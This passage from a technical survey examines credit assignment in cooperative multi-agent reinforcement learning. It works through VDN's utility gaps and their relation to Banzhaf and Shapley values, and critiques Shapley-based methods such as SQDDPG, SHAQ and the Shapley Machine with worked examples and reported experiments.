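This range can occur within one training run. Many methods explore by having each agent take a random action with some probability and the action it rates highest otherwise. Early in training that probability is close to 1, so each agent works about half the time. If it falls to 0.1 and both agents have come to prefer working, each works 95% of the time. Agent 1's gap then goes from 4 to 7.6 in the joint game and from 4 to 0.4 in the substitute game, though neither the game nor agent 1's available actions have changed.

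Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to measure. As both agents get closer to working all the time, the gap approaches 8 in the joint game and 0 in the substitute game. These are the difference rewards when both agents work, so the later gaps correctly describe the team as it now behaves. But a researcher who saw agent 1's gap nearly double could easily conclude that agent 1 had become more useful, even though only its partner had changed.

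If actions have costs, the data can also determine which action has the higher utility. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) analyses two agents that each look after one broken component. Say a repair costs 2 and a system failure costs 20. A series system fails unless both agents repair their components, and a parallel system fails only if neither does.

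With uniform data, the gap in favour of repairing is half the failure cost minus the repair cost, $10 - 2 = 8$, in both systems. VDN therefore has both agents repair in each, which wastes one repair in the parallel system. If the other agent repairs 95% of the time, the gap becomes 17 in the series system and −1 in the parallel system, where VDN now has the agent leave the component broken.

Bhustali and colleagues also report the utilities of a trained VDN in the Climb Game, a standard coordination test in which two agents each have three actions and bad combinations give rewards as low as -30. If agent 1 acts at random, the formula predicts that agent 2's utility for its third action will be 7.33 higher than for its second. If agent 1 always takes its third action, the formula predicts that agent 2's second action will have the higher utility, by 1. In the trained VDN, agent 1 chose its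 third action and agent 2's utility was 0.44 higher for its second action than for its third, which is close to the prediction for that choice by agent 1.

Another gap from the same run fits random play much better. The learned gap between agent 1's third and first actions was 10.49. It should be 10 if agent 2 acts at random, and 36 if agent 2 always takes its second action. The team had probably almost stopped trying agent 1's first action, so few later records corrected its utility. If so, two gaps in one trained network can reflect teammates' behaviour at different points in training.

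### Least squares and the Banzhaf value

With uniform data and a choice between working and idling, the gap is the agent's Banzhaf value. This follows from a result in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (Hammer and Holzman, 1992) about the linear function closest in squared error to any function that assigns a number to each string of zeros and ones. The coefficient of each variable in the linear function is the average change in the original function when that variable goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same.

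If 1 means that an agent works and 0 that it idles, each string is a coalition and the function gives its team reward. An agent's Banzhaf value is the average change in that reward when the agent switches from idling to working, taken over all combinations of the other agents' actions. Hammer and Holzman present the least-squares result as a new justification for using the Banzhaf index to measure voting power. In a one-step game with uniform data, VDN solves the same least-squares problem, so its utility gaps are the agents' Banzhaf values.

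In the three-agent game, the team earns 12 if everyone works and nothing otherwise. When an agent works, both others also work a quarter of the time, so the average reward is 3, and when it idles, the reward is always 0. The gap of 3 matches the Banzhaf value but not the Shapley value, which is 4. The best linear function is $-3$ plus 3 for each working agent, so it predicts 6 for the full team instead of 12.

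The fitted values depend on how often each coalition appears in the data. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) covers the case where each player joins a coalition independently with its own probability. The best-fitting coefficient is still the player's average added value, but coalitions that form more often get more weight in the average. In the three-agent game, if each agent works with probability $p$, the gap is $12p^2$. It is 3 when $p$ is 50% and 10.83 when $p$ is 95%, which is close to the difference reward of 12.

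Marichal and Mathonet also show that if all players share one probability, averaging the coefficient over every value of that probability from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. Here the average of $12p^2$ is 4. If each player's probability varies separately, the average is the Banzhaf value, which is 3 here.

Hammer and Holzman quote an earlier result showing that least squares can also produce the Shapley value directly, given particular weights on the coalitions and a requirement that the linear function match the full team's value exactly. VDN's loss has no such requirement, and its gaps are an average of the agent's added values, with weights determined by the team's behaviour during data collection.

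This link to cooperative game theory has limits. The "coalition" here is the set of agents that work at one step while the others idle, so the gap measures the value of an action rather than the value of an agent's presence on the team. If agents have more than two actions, a gap also averages over teammates' actions that don't correspond to being in or out of a coalition.

### What a sum leaves out

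When efforts interact, the best sum can be wrong about every outcome. Here are VDN's predictions with uniform data:

| Outcome | Joint game, actual | Joint game, VDN | Substitute game, actual | Substitute game, VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both idle | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| One works | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Both work | 8 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Every prediction is off by 2, and the gap is 4 for both agents in both games. Baisero and colleagues show that in VDN, a joint action's shortfall from the best joint action is the sum of the agents' individual shortfalls. VDN therefore predicts that if both agents are working and one switches to idling, the team loses 4. The real loss is 8 in the joint game and 0 in the substitute game. The gap of 4 is a correct average, but in neither game does the reward change by 4 when one agent switches its action.

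Marichal and Mathonet show how to measure the share of variation in the team reward that a linear fit explains. With uniform data, the share is two thirds in both two-agent games and 43% in the three-agent game. If each agent works 95% of the time, the share in the joint game rises to 97%, but VDN then predicts −7.2 when both agents idle, and the team would get 0. A low training loss can therefore mean only that the sum is accurate for the team's usual behavior, which is often not the behavior that a question about contribution concerns.

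In longer tasks, these errors also enter the targets. Wang and colleagues give an example with two agents and two actions each. If both take the first action, they earn 1 and stay in the same state. If their actions differ, they earn nothing and stay. If both take the second, they earn nothing and move to a state with no further rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is worth 10 if both always take the first action.

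Under uniform data, the best sum of utilities overestimates the value of the first joint action, and the next round's targets include that overestimate. The predicted value eventually grows by about 12.5% per round, without limit. Each agent's gap should be 5, but it also grows without limit. The formula still holds in every round, so the gap remains a difference between average targets, but those targets no longer match any return the team could earn.

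Wang and colleagues found that a deep-learning version of VDN also diverged on this task. Training was stable when each round used fresh data from agents that acted randomly at most 10% of the time. They also proved that, if random exploration is low enough, this kind of training has at least one stable solution with the best joint actions. So the uniform data that make gaps equal to Banzhaf values can cause training to diverge, while the data that kept training stable give gaps closer to difference rewards.

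The effect of this misfit on real performance is harder to isolate. Bhustali and colleagues trained agents to maintain systems with four components. When the system needed all four, maintenance costs in VDN's best run were about the same as under a near-optimal central planner. When any one component was enough, they were 15% higher. They suggest that sums suit the system that needs all four because every agent's effort matters. However, the best decentralised method, which used no value decomposition, also cost 6% more than the planner in the redundant system, so the sum can account for only part of the loss.

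### Records from many policies

The formula requires that the agents in the data chose their actions independently. This is a natural assumption at any one moment in training, since each agent acts on its own utilities and explores on its own. But VDN learns from a replay buffer, which Wang and colleagues describe as a mixture of policies from different stages. Mixing can correlate the agents' actions even if they were independent at every stage.

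Suppose half the records in the joint game come from early training, when each agent worked 50% of the time, and half from later, when each worked 95% of the time. In the combined records each agent works 72.5% of the time, so the formula would give a gap of $8 \times 0.725 = 5.8$. The actual least-squares gap is 5.07. It differs because a record in which one agent works is more likely to come from the later period, when the other agent was probably working too.

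The more serious problem is that an agent that contributes nothing can get credit. Suppose the joint game had a third agent with the same working habits as the other two in both periods, but no effect on the reward. With independent data, its gap would be exactly 0. With the mixed records, its gap is 0.41, and the other two agents' gaps are 4.99. The third agent's work helps VDN predict that both of the others are working, an interaction that the sum of their utilities can't fully express. In the separate game, the third agent would get no credit, because the sum of the other two agents' utilities fits the rewards exactly.

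How much this matters depends on how many different policies the buffer contains. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) points out that a buffer no larger than one training batch holds only fresh experience, while an unlimited one makes training resemble learning from a fixed dataset. The buffer for Bhustali and colleagues' VDN held 20,000 of the run's 2.5 million steps, or 0.8%. A buffer that small should cause little trouble once the agents' behaviour changes slowly.

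Learning from fixed records is more worrying. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (2025) calls it a common pitfall to assume that recorded joint behaviour splits into independent policies. Real records often contain several coordinated patterns. If each of $n$ agents independently copies its own part of $K$ such patterns, the team can produce $K^n$ joint actions, most of which match none of the recorded patterns.

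For example, one dataset for the Bridge task in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (2024) has 500 episodes that mix two solutions. In some episodes agent 1 steps back so that agent 2 can cross first, and in the others agent 2 steps back for agent 1. If we reduce each agent's behavior to a single choice between stepping back and crossing, the two agents never make the same choice in the dataset.

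Data with only two action combinations violate the other requirement, that every combination occur sometimes. VDN can fit those two perfectly while adding any amount to agent 1's utility for stepping back, as long as it subtracts the same amount from agent 2's utility for crossing. The gaps between an agent's utilities are therefore arbitrary, even though VDN sums the agents' utilities.

Wang and colleagues also assume that each agent's observation reveals the full state. They argue that this is nearly true in the StarCraft battles, where a living agent can see almost all the others. Even so, they added the full state to the observations in their own experiments. The assumption is false in Fetch, where a player sees only a small window.

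The gaps need this assumption less than the levels do. If the records come from one fixed set of independent policies, an agent's action depends only on its history and reveals nothing more about what its teammates have seen. The short argument given earlier then still works with the history $h_i$ in place of the state:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) - Q_i(h_i,b_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid h_i,a_i] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid h_i,b_i]$$

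The average now also covers everything the teammates might have seen, given what agent $i$ has seen. A gap can therefore be right on average across the situations that look the same to the agent, but wrong for the one it is in.

The utility levels have no such simple formula. In an appendix to the same paper, Wang and colleagues construct a task where each agent sees one binary digit of the state and has only one action, so no agent can affect the reward. An agent's utility still depends on whether it sees a 0 or a 1. The difference is that digit's coefficient in a regression of the reward on all the digits, so it measures how useful the agent's observation is for predicting the reward. They conclude that a general formula for the utilities is unlikely without their assumptions, but leave open whether slightly weaker assumptions would be enough.

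### Why other mixers lose the formula

The formula depends on two properties of sums: the best fit determines every joint value, and each agent's gap is the same whatever its teammates do. QMIX has neither. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, give a game where two agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they differ. The best sum predicts 0.5 for every outcome, with gaps of 0. QMIX has two equally good fits:

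| Outcome | Actual | One best fit | Other best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first action | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| They differ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both choose the second action | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Both agents prefer the first action in one fit and the second action in the other. So even the sign of a QMIX utility gap can be arbitrary, and its size can change whenever the mixer rescales the agent's utilities.

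The data still affect QMIX's fit because, as Rashid and colleagues note, a replay buffer weights each joint action by how often the team took it. They deliberately change the weighting, giving less weight to errors on joint actions that are not the best. They prove that with suitable weights, the fit always identifies the best joint action, which QMIX with equal weights can miss. This improves the team's choices but does not make a utility gap an average of the agent's added values. Wang and colleagues leave QMIX's monotonic mixing to future work.

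The formula doesn't apply to QPLEX because QPLEX can represent too many joint value functions. Wang and colleagues prove that a method able to represent every joint value function compatible with IGM can match its targets exactly, if the observations reveal the state and the data cover every joint action. How the data weight those actions then doesn't affect the solution. VDN's gaps are averages because VDN only sums utilities, so it can't represent how an agent's contribution varies between situations. QPLEX can store that variation in its mixing weights, so its utilities don't have to average over it.

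## The case for building Shapley values into training

Some researchers agree that ordinary utilities measure contribution poorly, and think this is because training constrains them too little. They propose adding the constraints that a fair division of the team's return should satisfy. The Shapley axioms are an obvious choice because only one division satisfies all of them.

VDN can fit the separate game with utilities of 6 and 2 for working, or with 1 and 7 if agent 2 also has a utility of 5 for idling. If an idle agent counts as absent, the dummy-player axiom rules out the second set, because an agent that adds nothing must get 0. Setting both agents' idling utilities to 0 leaves 6 and 2 as the only fit, so VDN can no longer shift value between the agents.

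However, applying the axiom in training requires knowing what reward the team would earn without each agent. Much of the case depends on where the methods get that information.

### SQDDPG learns marginal contributions directly

The earliest of these methods is SQDDPG, from the 2019 *Shapley Q-value* paper by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the Wang and colleagues who derived VDN's formula). They regard the usual practice of giving every agent the whole team reward as an equal split, because dividing that reward by the number of agents wouldn't change which actions are best. An equal split ignores who did what, so SQDDPG is meant to replace it with shares based on contribution.

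Each agent has a policy network that chooses its actions and a critic that scores them. Training works as follows:

1. The algorithm samples a random order in which the agents join the team. The agents that join before agent $i$ form a coalition $C$.
2. Agent $i$'s critic takes in the state and the actions of agent $i$ and the coalition, with zeros in place of everyone else's actions. It outputs an estimate $\hat\Phi_i$ of what agent $i$ adds to the coalition.
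3. The algorithm repeats this for several sampled orders and takes the plain average of the estimates. That average is the agent's Shapley Q-value.
4. It adds up all the agents' Shapley Q-values and trains the sum to predict the team's return, using the undivided team reward.
5. Each agent's policy shifts towards actions that raise its own Shapley Q-value.

Wang and colleagues' network directly estimates how much agent $i$ changes each coalition's value, because they consider it difficult and unstable to learn the value with and without the agent and subtract. The method therefore has no coalition values against which to check its estimates.

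The rewards affect the critics only through the fourth step, which depends only on the sum of the credits. As in VDN, adding a constant to one agent's credits and subtracting it from another's leaves every prediction unchanged. SQDDPG therefore enforces the efficiency axiom, at least approximately, but its loss doesn't require an agent that contributes nothing to get 0 credit. Averaging over joining orders follows the Shapley formula but doesn't ensure that the numbers being averaged are correct.

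SQDDPG trains good teams. In the hardest version of a traffic task, up to 20 cars cross four connected junctions, each choosing between gas and brake. Teams trained with SQDDPG avoided all collisions in 87.0% of episodes, compared with 85.3% for COMA and 65.0% for independent learners of the same type.

### Whether closeness to the prey is contribution

Wang and colleagues also tested the credits themselves, in a game where three predators chase a randomly moving prey. They reasoned that a predator closer to the prey is more likely to catch it and so contributes more. They measured the correlation between each predator's credit and the inverse of its distance to the prey on 1,000 randomly selected transitions.

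| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SQDDPG | 0.321 |
| COMA | 0.127 |
| Independent A2C | 0.051 |
| MADDPG | 0.009 |
| Independent DDPG | 0.006 |

SQDDPG's correlation of 0.321 is clearly the highest, but it is modest, since a straight-line fit on inverse distance explains about 10% of the variation in the credits. The baselines are also easy to beat on this measure. In MADDPG and the two independent methods, each agent's critic predicts the whole team's return, so there is little reason to expect its output to follow that agent's own distance. Only COMA among the baselines is designed to separate the agents' contributions, and the test didn't include VDN or QMIX.

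Closeness may also be the wrong standard. At each step, the team reward is minus the distance between the prey and the *nearest* predator, plus 10 if any predator catches the prey. Suppose the predators are at distances 1, 2 and 4, so the reward is −1. Without the nearest predator, the reward would be −2, so that predator's presence adds 1. Removing either of the other two would leave the reward at −1.

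The Shapley value gives the test more support. If a coalition's value is minus its shortest distance to the prey, and an empty coalition is worth 0, the predators' Shapley values are about 0.67, −0.33 and −1.33. Closer predators get higher values, even though removing either of the two farther predators would not change this step's reward. Over a whole chase, a distant predator could also matter if the prey moves towards it.

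Correct Shapley values should produce a positive correlation, but such a correlation is weak evidence that the learned values are correct. A method that scored each predator only by its own distance would do better on this test without using any information about the team. Three predators form only eight coalitions, so the researchers could have run each one in the simulator and compared the credits with exact Shapley values, but they didn't report such a comparison.

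### SHAQ and the Markov Shapley value

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, brought the idea to Q-learning. They define what agent $i$ adds to a coalition $C$ in state $s$ as

$$\Phi_i(s\mid C) = \max_{\pi_C} V^{\pi_{C\cup\{i\}}}(s) - \max_{\pi_C} V^{\pi_C}(s)$$

where $V^{\pi_C}(s)$ is the expected future reward if the members of $C$ follow the policies $\pi_C$. In both terms, the coalition chooses the best policies for its own members. The Markov Shapley value is the average of these additions with the usual Shapley weights. In the separate game with both agents working, it is 6 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2.

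The learning rule is close to VDN's. Its temporal-difference error is

$$\Delta = r + \gamma\sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i') - \sum_i \delta_i(s,a_i)\,Q_i(s,a_i)$$

The factor $\delta_i$ is 1 when agent $i$ takes the action it rates highest, and a learned number otherwise. If $\delta_i$ were always 1, SHAQ would be the same as VDN.

Coalitions enter the rule only through this learned number. The algorithm samples ten coalitions, averages the utilities of the teammates in each, and feeds that average and agent $i$'s own utility into a small network. The result is at least 1. In a battle between five marines and six enemies, it settled at about 1.10. SHAQ therefore differed from VDN there mainly by giving about 10% more weight to the utilities of actions that the agents didn't rate highest. This affected performance, since teams did worse when the researchers fixed the number by hand at values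 near 1.10. But the rule never estimates what a coalition would earn by itself.

### The credits SHAQ produced

Wang and colleagues present SHAQ's credits as evidence that it measures contributions. In one experiment, eight predators hunt eight prey on a grid. The team earns 10 when two predators capture a prey together and pays a penalty when one tries alone. The researchers show the credits of individual predators in a few frames:

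| What the two predators were doing | Credits |
|---|---|
| Capturing a prey together | 4.29 and 4.06 |
| Standing beside a prey without capturing it | 3.29 and 3.12 |
| Far from any prey | 2.47 and 2.84 |

The order is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish a measure of contribution from an ordinary prediction of reward. A predator beside a prey can expect 10 points soon, and a utility trained to help predict the team's return should reflect that. Capturing should also have a higher utility than standing still, because otherwise the agent wouldn't choose it. The paper doesn't show VDN's credits for the same frames, so readers can't tell whether the Shapley theory improved the credits.

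In one StarCraft example, a battle with three marines, one marine faces away from the enemy and is out of range. Its credit is 0.84, which Wang and colleagues describe as around 0 and take as confirmation that SHAQ identifies agents that add nothing. The axiom requires exactly 0 for such an agent, and this marine might not be one, because it could still rejoin the fight and affect the team's future reward. Of the two marines that are fighting, the one with less health has the higher credit. The researchers say it contributed more because it took more attacks, but a viewer could as easily conclude that it was badly positioned.

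When all three marines played optimally, SHAQ gave them almost identical credits. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX did too, which surprised the researchers. Identical units doing similar work should have similar Shapley values, but an equal split that ignored contribution would look the same, so the credits from this battle don't show whether the methods measured contribution.

A harder battle, with three Stalkers and five Zealots on the team, is more informative. SHAQ's credits under optimal play were still about equal, while VDN's were not. QMIX and QPLEX gave the lowest credit to the agent that was kiting, which the researchers consider an important role. In another frame, SHAQ gave a credit near 0 to an agent that had abandoned its teammates, while QMIX, in a separate battle, gave a fleeing agent the highest credit shown. VDN also gave a fleeing agent a credit near 0, but Wang and colleagues call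 that a coincidence. The frame is a good counterexample to reading QMIX's utilities as contributions, but it doesn't favour SHAQ over VDN.

### Equal credit for unequal work

SHAQ's equal credits also follow from its theory. Wang and colleagues assume that each agent's optimal value is related to the team's by

$$Q_i^{*}(s,a_i) = w_i(s,a_i)\,Q^{*}(s,\mathbf{a}) - b_i(s)$$

and derive a solution in which $w_i = 1/n$ whenever agent $i$ takes its best action. If all agents act optimally, each gets an equal share of the team's value. They call this extremely fair, because agents that perform optimally get the same credit "regardless of their roles".

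In the separate game, that gives each agent 4. Under the paper's definition, the Markov Shapley values are 6 and 2, so the solution does not compute the quantity the method is named after. It also brings back the equal split that SQDDPG was meant to replace.

The SHAQ paper notes in a footnote that other solutions exist, but does not explain why training would reach the equal one. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25, for example, would give the correct 6 and 2. The learning rule does not favour either solution, because when every agent takes its best action, each $\delta_i$ is 1 and the loss depends only on the sum of the utilities. Utilities of 4 and 4, 6 and 2, or 1 and 7 therefore fit the outcome equally well. Sharing one network among the agents may favour equal credits, but because of the architecture, not because equal credits are fair.

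The formula has a further problem with agents that contribute nothing. The offsets $b_i$ are supposed to let such an agent have a value of 0 while the team's value stays positive. But the theory also requires every $w_i$ to be positive, no $b_i$ to be negative, and

$$\sum_i \frac{b_i(s)}{w_i(s,a_i)} = 0$$

A sum of terms that can't be negative is 0 only if every term is 0, so every $b_i$ must be 0. Each agent's value is then a positive fraction of the team's. If we add to the separate game a third agent that does nothing, the equal solution gives it $8/3$, although the dummy-player axiom requires 0.

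### What the theory assumes about coalitions

Both SQDDPG and SHAQ assume that merging two separate coalitions never loses value. The substitute game violates this assumption because each agent can earn 8 alone, but the two together earn only 8, not 16. Real teams often have this kind of redundancy in case a member fails. The Shapley value still exists in this game and is 4 for each agent, but the theory that connects it to training no longer applies.

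Wang and colleagues rely on the assumption to show that Shapley values lie in the core, the set of divisions under which no group of agents could do better by leaving. The assumption is too weak to guarantee this. The glove market described earlier satisfies it, because merging groups never loses value. But the owner of the left glove and one owner of a right glove together get about 83 cents, when they could earn $1 without the third trader. The standard result requires a convex game, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. This matters less for measuring contributions than for the claim that Shapley credits lead to the best team policy.

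SHAQ's proofs also assume that an agent's policy doesn't depend on which coalition it joins. That excludes the earlier case of an agent that idles only while its teammate works. The theory also requires nonnegative rewards, but the predator game used to test SHAQ has penalties.

A more basic difficulty is that only the full team acts. Wang and colleagues say that information about coalitions may be unknown, so they assume coalitions exist in the background and train only on observable quantities such as the team reward. But if both agents always work, such training can't distinguish the separate game from the joint and substitute games, even though the separate game has different Shapley values from the other two.

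Exploration can supply some of the missing information if "absent" means "idle", since agents sometimes idle during training. SQDDPG uses zeros to mark an agent as missing from the network's input, which doesn't necessarily mean the agent is idle. The reward in the training data still comes from a team in which that agent acted, so the network's output for a partial team is an extrapolation, and training never compares it with the return of a real partial team.

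### Crediting an action as if teammates cooperate

One later approach drops the average over coalitions. *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks in which two robot arms must lift an object together. Suppose the team earns 8 if both arms lift, loses 4 if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does. If the second arm lifts only 20% of the time, the first arm's average reward is −1.6 for lifting and −0.8 for idling. If the first arm learns from these averages, it will stop lifting, even though the team earns the most when both lift.

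Their method first learns a utility that depends on the actions of the teammates an agent can see. It then computes a greedy marginal contribution:

$$\phi_i^{*}(h_i,a_i) = Q_i(h_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}^{*},a_i) - Q_i(h_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}^{*},a_i^{\text{lazy}})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}^{*}$ is the teammates' part of the best joint action, and the lazy action is what the agent would do alone. This is a difference reward that assumes ideal teammates. In the example, agent 1's credit for lifting is $8-(-4)=12$, which encourages it to keep trying.

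The same assumption makes the credit a poor record of what happened. If agent 2 idled, agent 1's lifting reduced the team's reward by 4, but agent 1's credit is still 12. The credits also don't divide the team's reward between the agents, since they add up to 24 when both lift and the reward is 8.

The researchers raised the penalty in their lifting task in steps from 0 to 0.3, and only their method solved every version. The baselines included an earlier method based on Shapley values. To show that the credits are interpretable, they examined one situation in which all agents were in position to lift. Lifting earned more credit when the teammates also lifted than when they didn't, and the gap grew as training progressed. Liu and colleagues judge this reasonable because it matches prior knowledge of the task. This is a useful check, but it doesn't test whether the credits are the right size.

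### Half a wage and half a bonus

More recent work is more cautious about relying on estimated Shapley values. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, write that accurate values are hard to calculate when agents' actions are strongly coupled, as in tasks for pairs of robot hands. They compare their solution to a salary with a performance bonus. Half of the team's value goes to the agents in equal shares, and the other half according to their Shapley values:

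$$x_i = \frac{v(N)}{2n} + \frac{\phi_i}{2}$$

In the separate game, this gives $2+3=5$ to agent 1 and $2+1=3$ to agent 2. The formula makes training steadier but violates the dummy-player axiom, because an agent that does nothing still gets a share of the half that is split equally.

Ding and colleagues claim to prove that this division is always in the core of a convex game. The separate game is a counterexample because it meets their definition of a convex game, but agent 1 gets only 5 when it could earn 6 alone. Their proof wrongly gives each coalition's members an equal share of half that coalition's value, while the formula divides half the full team's value.

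Like SQDDPG, the method estimates the Shapley half using sampled coalitions and a central critic. Ding and colleagues argue that such a critic can evaluate different coalitions effectively, but it is trained on the whole team's return. They judge the method by team performance on 21 tasks and report that it beat the baselines. On three tasks, a version trained only on estimated Shapley values and one trained only on the shared reward both did worse than the mixture. This suggests that the estimates carry some useful information but aren't reliable enough to train on alone.

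Other methods try to fill in the missing coalitions with a model of the environment. Han and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict state changes and rewards, then used them to estimate coalition values. Chai and colleagues (2024) did the same with more powerful models. This at least gives each coalition a separate value, but the estimates depend on how accurately the model predicts outcomes for partial teams, and those teams may be unlike anything in its training data.

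### Satisfying the axioms instead of computing the value

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, take the most direct approach. They want agents to cooperate with teammates that the designer doesn't control, and they see the need to learn many coalition values as a cause of instability in earlier methods. Their Shapley Machine doesn't learn coalition values. It learns one value function per agent and tries to make these functions satisfy the axioms:

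- For efficiency, it adjusts each agent's reward to account for the other agents' values, and penalises any gap between the sum of the values and the team's return.
- For symmetry, it relies on network designs that treat all agents alike apart from an identity label.
- For linearity, a stronger form of additivity, it trains on a weighted mixture of targets that look different numbers of steps ahead. The number of targets equals the number of non-empty coalitions, such as 7 for three agents.

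Since only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms, Wang and colleagues conclude that the learned functions are exactly the Shapley values.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an equal split also satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity in the form the algorithm uses. Its shares add up to the total, identical agents get the same share, and each share is linear in the team's value. An equal split fails only the requirement that an agent that adds nothing gets 0, which Wang and colleagues say is already built into the way they represent a game.

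Their representation is a standard one. Any cooperative game is a weighted sum of basis games, each of which pays out only if all members of a particular coalition are present. The Shapley value divides each basis game's weighted payoff equally among the members of its coalition, so the weights contain all the information about who contributes. With two agents and basis games that pay 8, the correct weights for the three example games are easy to work out. The last row shows the weights that the Shapley Machine's formula gives for two agents at its usual setting in small teams:

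| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate game | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Joint game | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Substitute game | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley Machine | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The algorithm takes its weights from a fixed geometric sequence common in reinforcement learning, rather than estimating them from the team's experience, so they are the same for every game. Taken literally, they would give the agents Shapley values of 4.09 and 3.91 in all three games, and the difference depends only on which agent is listed first. In training, the weights control how far into the future the targets extend, and contain no information about which agent produced the reward.

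The weights must also be positive, which excludes the substitute game. Wang and colleagues say this restriction loses no generality, because any game can be converted into one where merging coalitions never reduces their total value. For the substitute game, the conversion raises the pair's value from 8 to 16, which is more than the team can earn.

The algorithm also enforces efficiency only weakly. In the experiments, the adjustment to each agent's reward had a coefficient of 0.01, and the penalty on the sum had a coefficient of 0.01 or less, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary value loss. In a one-step game where two agents always receive a team reward of 8, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 gives each agent a value of about 7.8, ignoring the implementation's reward rescaling. The values total about 15.5, nearly twice the team reward, because each agent has mostly learned to predict the whole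 team's return.

A companion method, the Banzhaf Machine, drops the efficiency axiom and gives every agent the full team reward. In the two largest battles it was identical to the baseline algorithms, so its name is weak evidence of what its values measure.

The methods may still be useful for training. One version of the Shapley Machine coordinated better than its baseline with teammates from unfamiliar training runs in every scenario except the largest. Results with unfamiliar types of teammate were more mixed, and the version without the efficiency axiom was often as good or better. These experiments measure returns and generalisation, but they don't compare any agent's learned value with its exact Shapley value, even in a pursuit game with only three pursuers.

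## Whether learned credits track contributions in trained teams

Training allows many different sets of credits, but each trained network learns only one, and that one could still track the agents' contributions. Finding out whether it does requires experiments. A few frames of play, or the distance between a predator and its prey, give only weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from changing something, such as which agent a weight belongs to or what an agent does, and measuring the effect.

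### Shuffling the agents in QMIX's mixer

QMIX's mixing network normally receives the agents' utilities in a fixed order, so it can learn to treat agent 1 differently from agent 2. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues, in their work on contrastive identity-aware learning, randomly shuffled the utilities' order at every training epoch. The architecture stayed the same, but no weight in the mixer could consistently correspond to a particular agent.

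The experiment compared shuffled and ordinary QMIX on two StarCraft II maps. In 2c_vs_64zg, two Colossi face 64 Zerglings, so there are only two possible orders. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots, and the eight agents have 40,320 possible orders. Both versions of QMIX used the same settings, including batches of 32 episodes and a discount factor of 0.99. Random exploration fell from 100% of actions to 5%, over 50,000 steps on the first map and 500,000 on the second. The shuffled version performed about as well as ordinary QMIX on both maps.

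So a team can play well even if its mixer can't distinguish between agents. The evidence is stronger for the first map, where ordinary QMIX won 91% of battles with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points over five runs, so a large loss from shuffling would have stood out. On the second map it won 38% with a standard deviation of 34 points, which could hide a large effect. Agent-specific weights should matter most on this second map, because it has two types of unit, while the two Colossi on the first map are identical.

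Liu and colleagues also compared the credits themselves. At each step they turned the agents' gradient credits $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into shares that sum to 1, using the softmax function:

$$d_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

They then measured how much the shares from two trained networks differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical. They averaged it over 30 recorded episodes, 10 each from ordinary QMIX, shuffled QMIX and a version with their own remedy. Ordinary and shuffled QMIX had similar shares, so Liu and colleagues conclude that QMIX is insensitive to the agents' identities.

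This comparison is harder to interpret than the win rates because softmax depends on the size of the credits as well as their ratio. Credits of 0.5 and 0.1 become shares of 0.60 and 0.40, but credits of 5 and 1 become shares of 0.98 and 0.02. Two networks with small credits will look similar even if one agent's credit is five times the other's. The comparison also lacks a pair of ordinary QMIX networks from different random starts, which would show how much divergence to expect by chance.

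The size of a trained network's credits is not stable either. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* tracked QMIX in a game where three predators chase a faster prey. The predators' average gradient credit kept rising during training, while the predicted joint value grew without limit and the team's performance collapsed. Penalising large gradient credits slowed their growth early in training, but the utilities grew instead. This fits the earlier point that a mixer can offset smaller credits with larger utilities, and vice versa. A rise in a predator's credit during training therefore does not necessarily mean that the predator has become more important.

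Shuffling also doesn't change the agents' own networks, so it doesn't show that their utilities lack information about contributions. VDN's weights are always equal, yet its utility gaps in the separate game still match what each agent's work adds. A shuffled QMIX could likewise keep this information in its utilities, which the experiment did not compare with anything.

### Training credits to be distinguishable

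Liu and colleagues regard the similar credits as a fault because, they argue, agents that get indistinguishable credits learn similar behaviour, like football players who all run to the ball. To fix this, they add a second training objective that rewards the mixer for giving each agent a recognisable pattern of credits.

For each agent $k$, the algorithm collects the gradient credits from a whole episode into a list $x^k$. It also learns an identity vector $w^k$ of the same length. The extra loss for that agent is

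$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\log \frac{e^{x^k \cdot w^k}}{\sum_j e^{x^j \cdot w^k}}$$

The loss is small when agent $k$'s credits match its identity vector much better than the other agents' credits do. Training minimises the usual temporal-difference loss plus a small multiple of this one. The table gives average win rates over the last 500,000 training steps, in percent:

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with the remedy | QPLEX | QPLEX with the remedy |
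|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | 89 | 95 | 80 | 82 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 91 | 95 | 83 | 88 |
| 7sz | 33 | 29 | 49 | 58 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 36 | 49 | 13 | 63 |
| corridor | 58 | 80 | 38 | 27 |
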